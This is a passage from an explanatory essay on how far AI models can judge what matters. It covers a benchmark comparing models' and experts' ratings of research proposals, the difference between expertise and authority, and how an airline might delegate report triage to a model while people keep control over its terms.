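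No score exists for whether a research project is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses experts' opinions instead. Experienced AI safety researchers rated research proposals written by a model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their ratings. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals that the researchers rated confidently and at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researchers in 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing.

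So models that choose experiments better than experts may still be mediocre at choosing projects, at least by the experts' standard. But that standard is unreliable. Before they talked, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, and some of the disagreement came from misreading a proposal. A model with better judgement than the researchers would also have scored badly. Because the test used so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, and newer models have come out since the test in August.

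Baig and colleagues noticed that when two proposals answered the same question, the models seemed to give too much weight to how well each answered it. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, when the proposals answered different questions. Judging how well a proposal answers its question is close to checking an output, but choosing between proposals in this study also meant judging whether the project would be useful.

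Sometimes no further goal can settle a choice between goals. Suppose the airline could ground every aircraft for inspection after any report of a smell. This would slightly reduce the risk of a crash but delay thousands of passengers. A model could estimate both effects better than any person. But two people who accept its estimates may still disagree about how much delay the reduction in risk is worth, and no experiment would show which of them is right.

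### Knowing what matters and having the right to decide

Experts may know best which faults are dangerous, but that gives them no special right to decide how much danger other people should accept. The Denver council separated these roles by having ballistics experts rate the bullets on criteria that policymakers chose. The AI Act also reflects this difference, since it requires the two people who confirm a biometric match to have "the necessary competence, training and authority", in the wording reproduced by the data protection firm DATUREX.

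Organisations often assign oversight of AI to people who lack either the expertise to judge its work or the authority to act on what they find. One of the developers in the interviews used agents that a different team had set up, and had no say in which model they ran on. This developer could correct a fault each time it recurred, but could not change the configuration that caused it. Gaube and colleagues warn that giving people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to prevent it creates an illusion of control. The developer who released a feature in an unfamiliar language had the authority to approve the code but little basis for judging it.

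If a model judges relevance better than any person, its owners could reasonably give it some authority to decide what is relevant. Hospitals already let nurses adjust the alarm limits for one patient without asking a committee. An airline could likewise let a model decide each month which kinds of report to forward. The strongest reason for delegating is that people could die if a less accurate person had to make every such decision.

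People must still decide which settings the model may change, who is told about the changes and who can reverse them. If the model also set these terms, the airline would have given up the decision rather than delegated it. The people who can reverse a change must also be able to tell when they should. The colonoscopy studies did not test whether that ability declines in people who no longer set priorities.

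A model that predicts what people would decide after careful discussion does not remove the need to ask them. The airline could check the model's predictions only by holding some real discussions and comparing the results. Even if a discussion would only confirm a prediction, taking part lets people ask for reasons, object and change their minds later, which a prediction does not.

The airline could divide the work accordingly. The model might propose forwarding every report of a strange smell or an unwell pilot, and estimate that this would add 12 reports a month and catch nearly all the fume incidents. The safety officer would check the estimate against a sample of old reports. Whoever is responsible for the airline's safety and controls its budget would then decide whether the 12 extra reports are worth the staff time.
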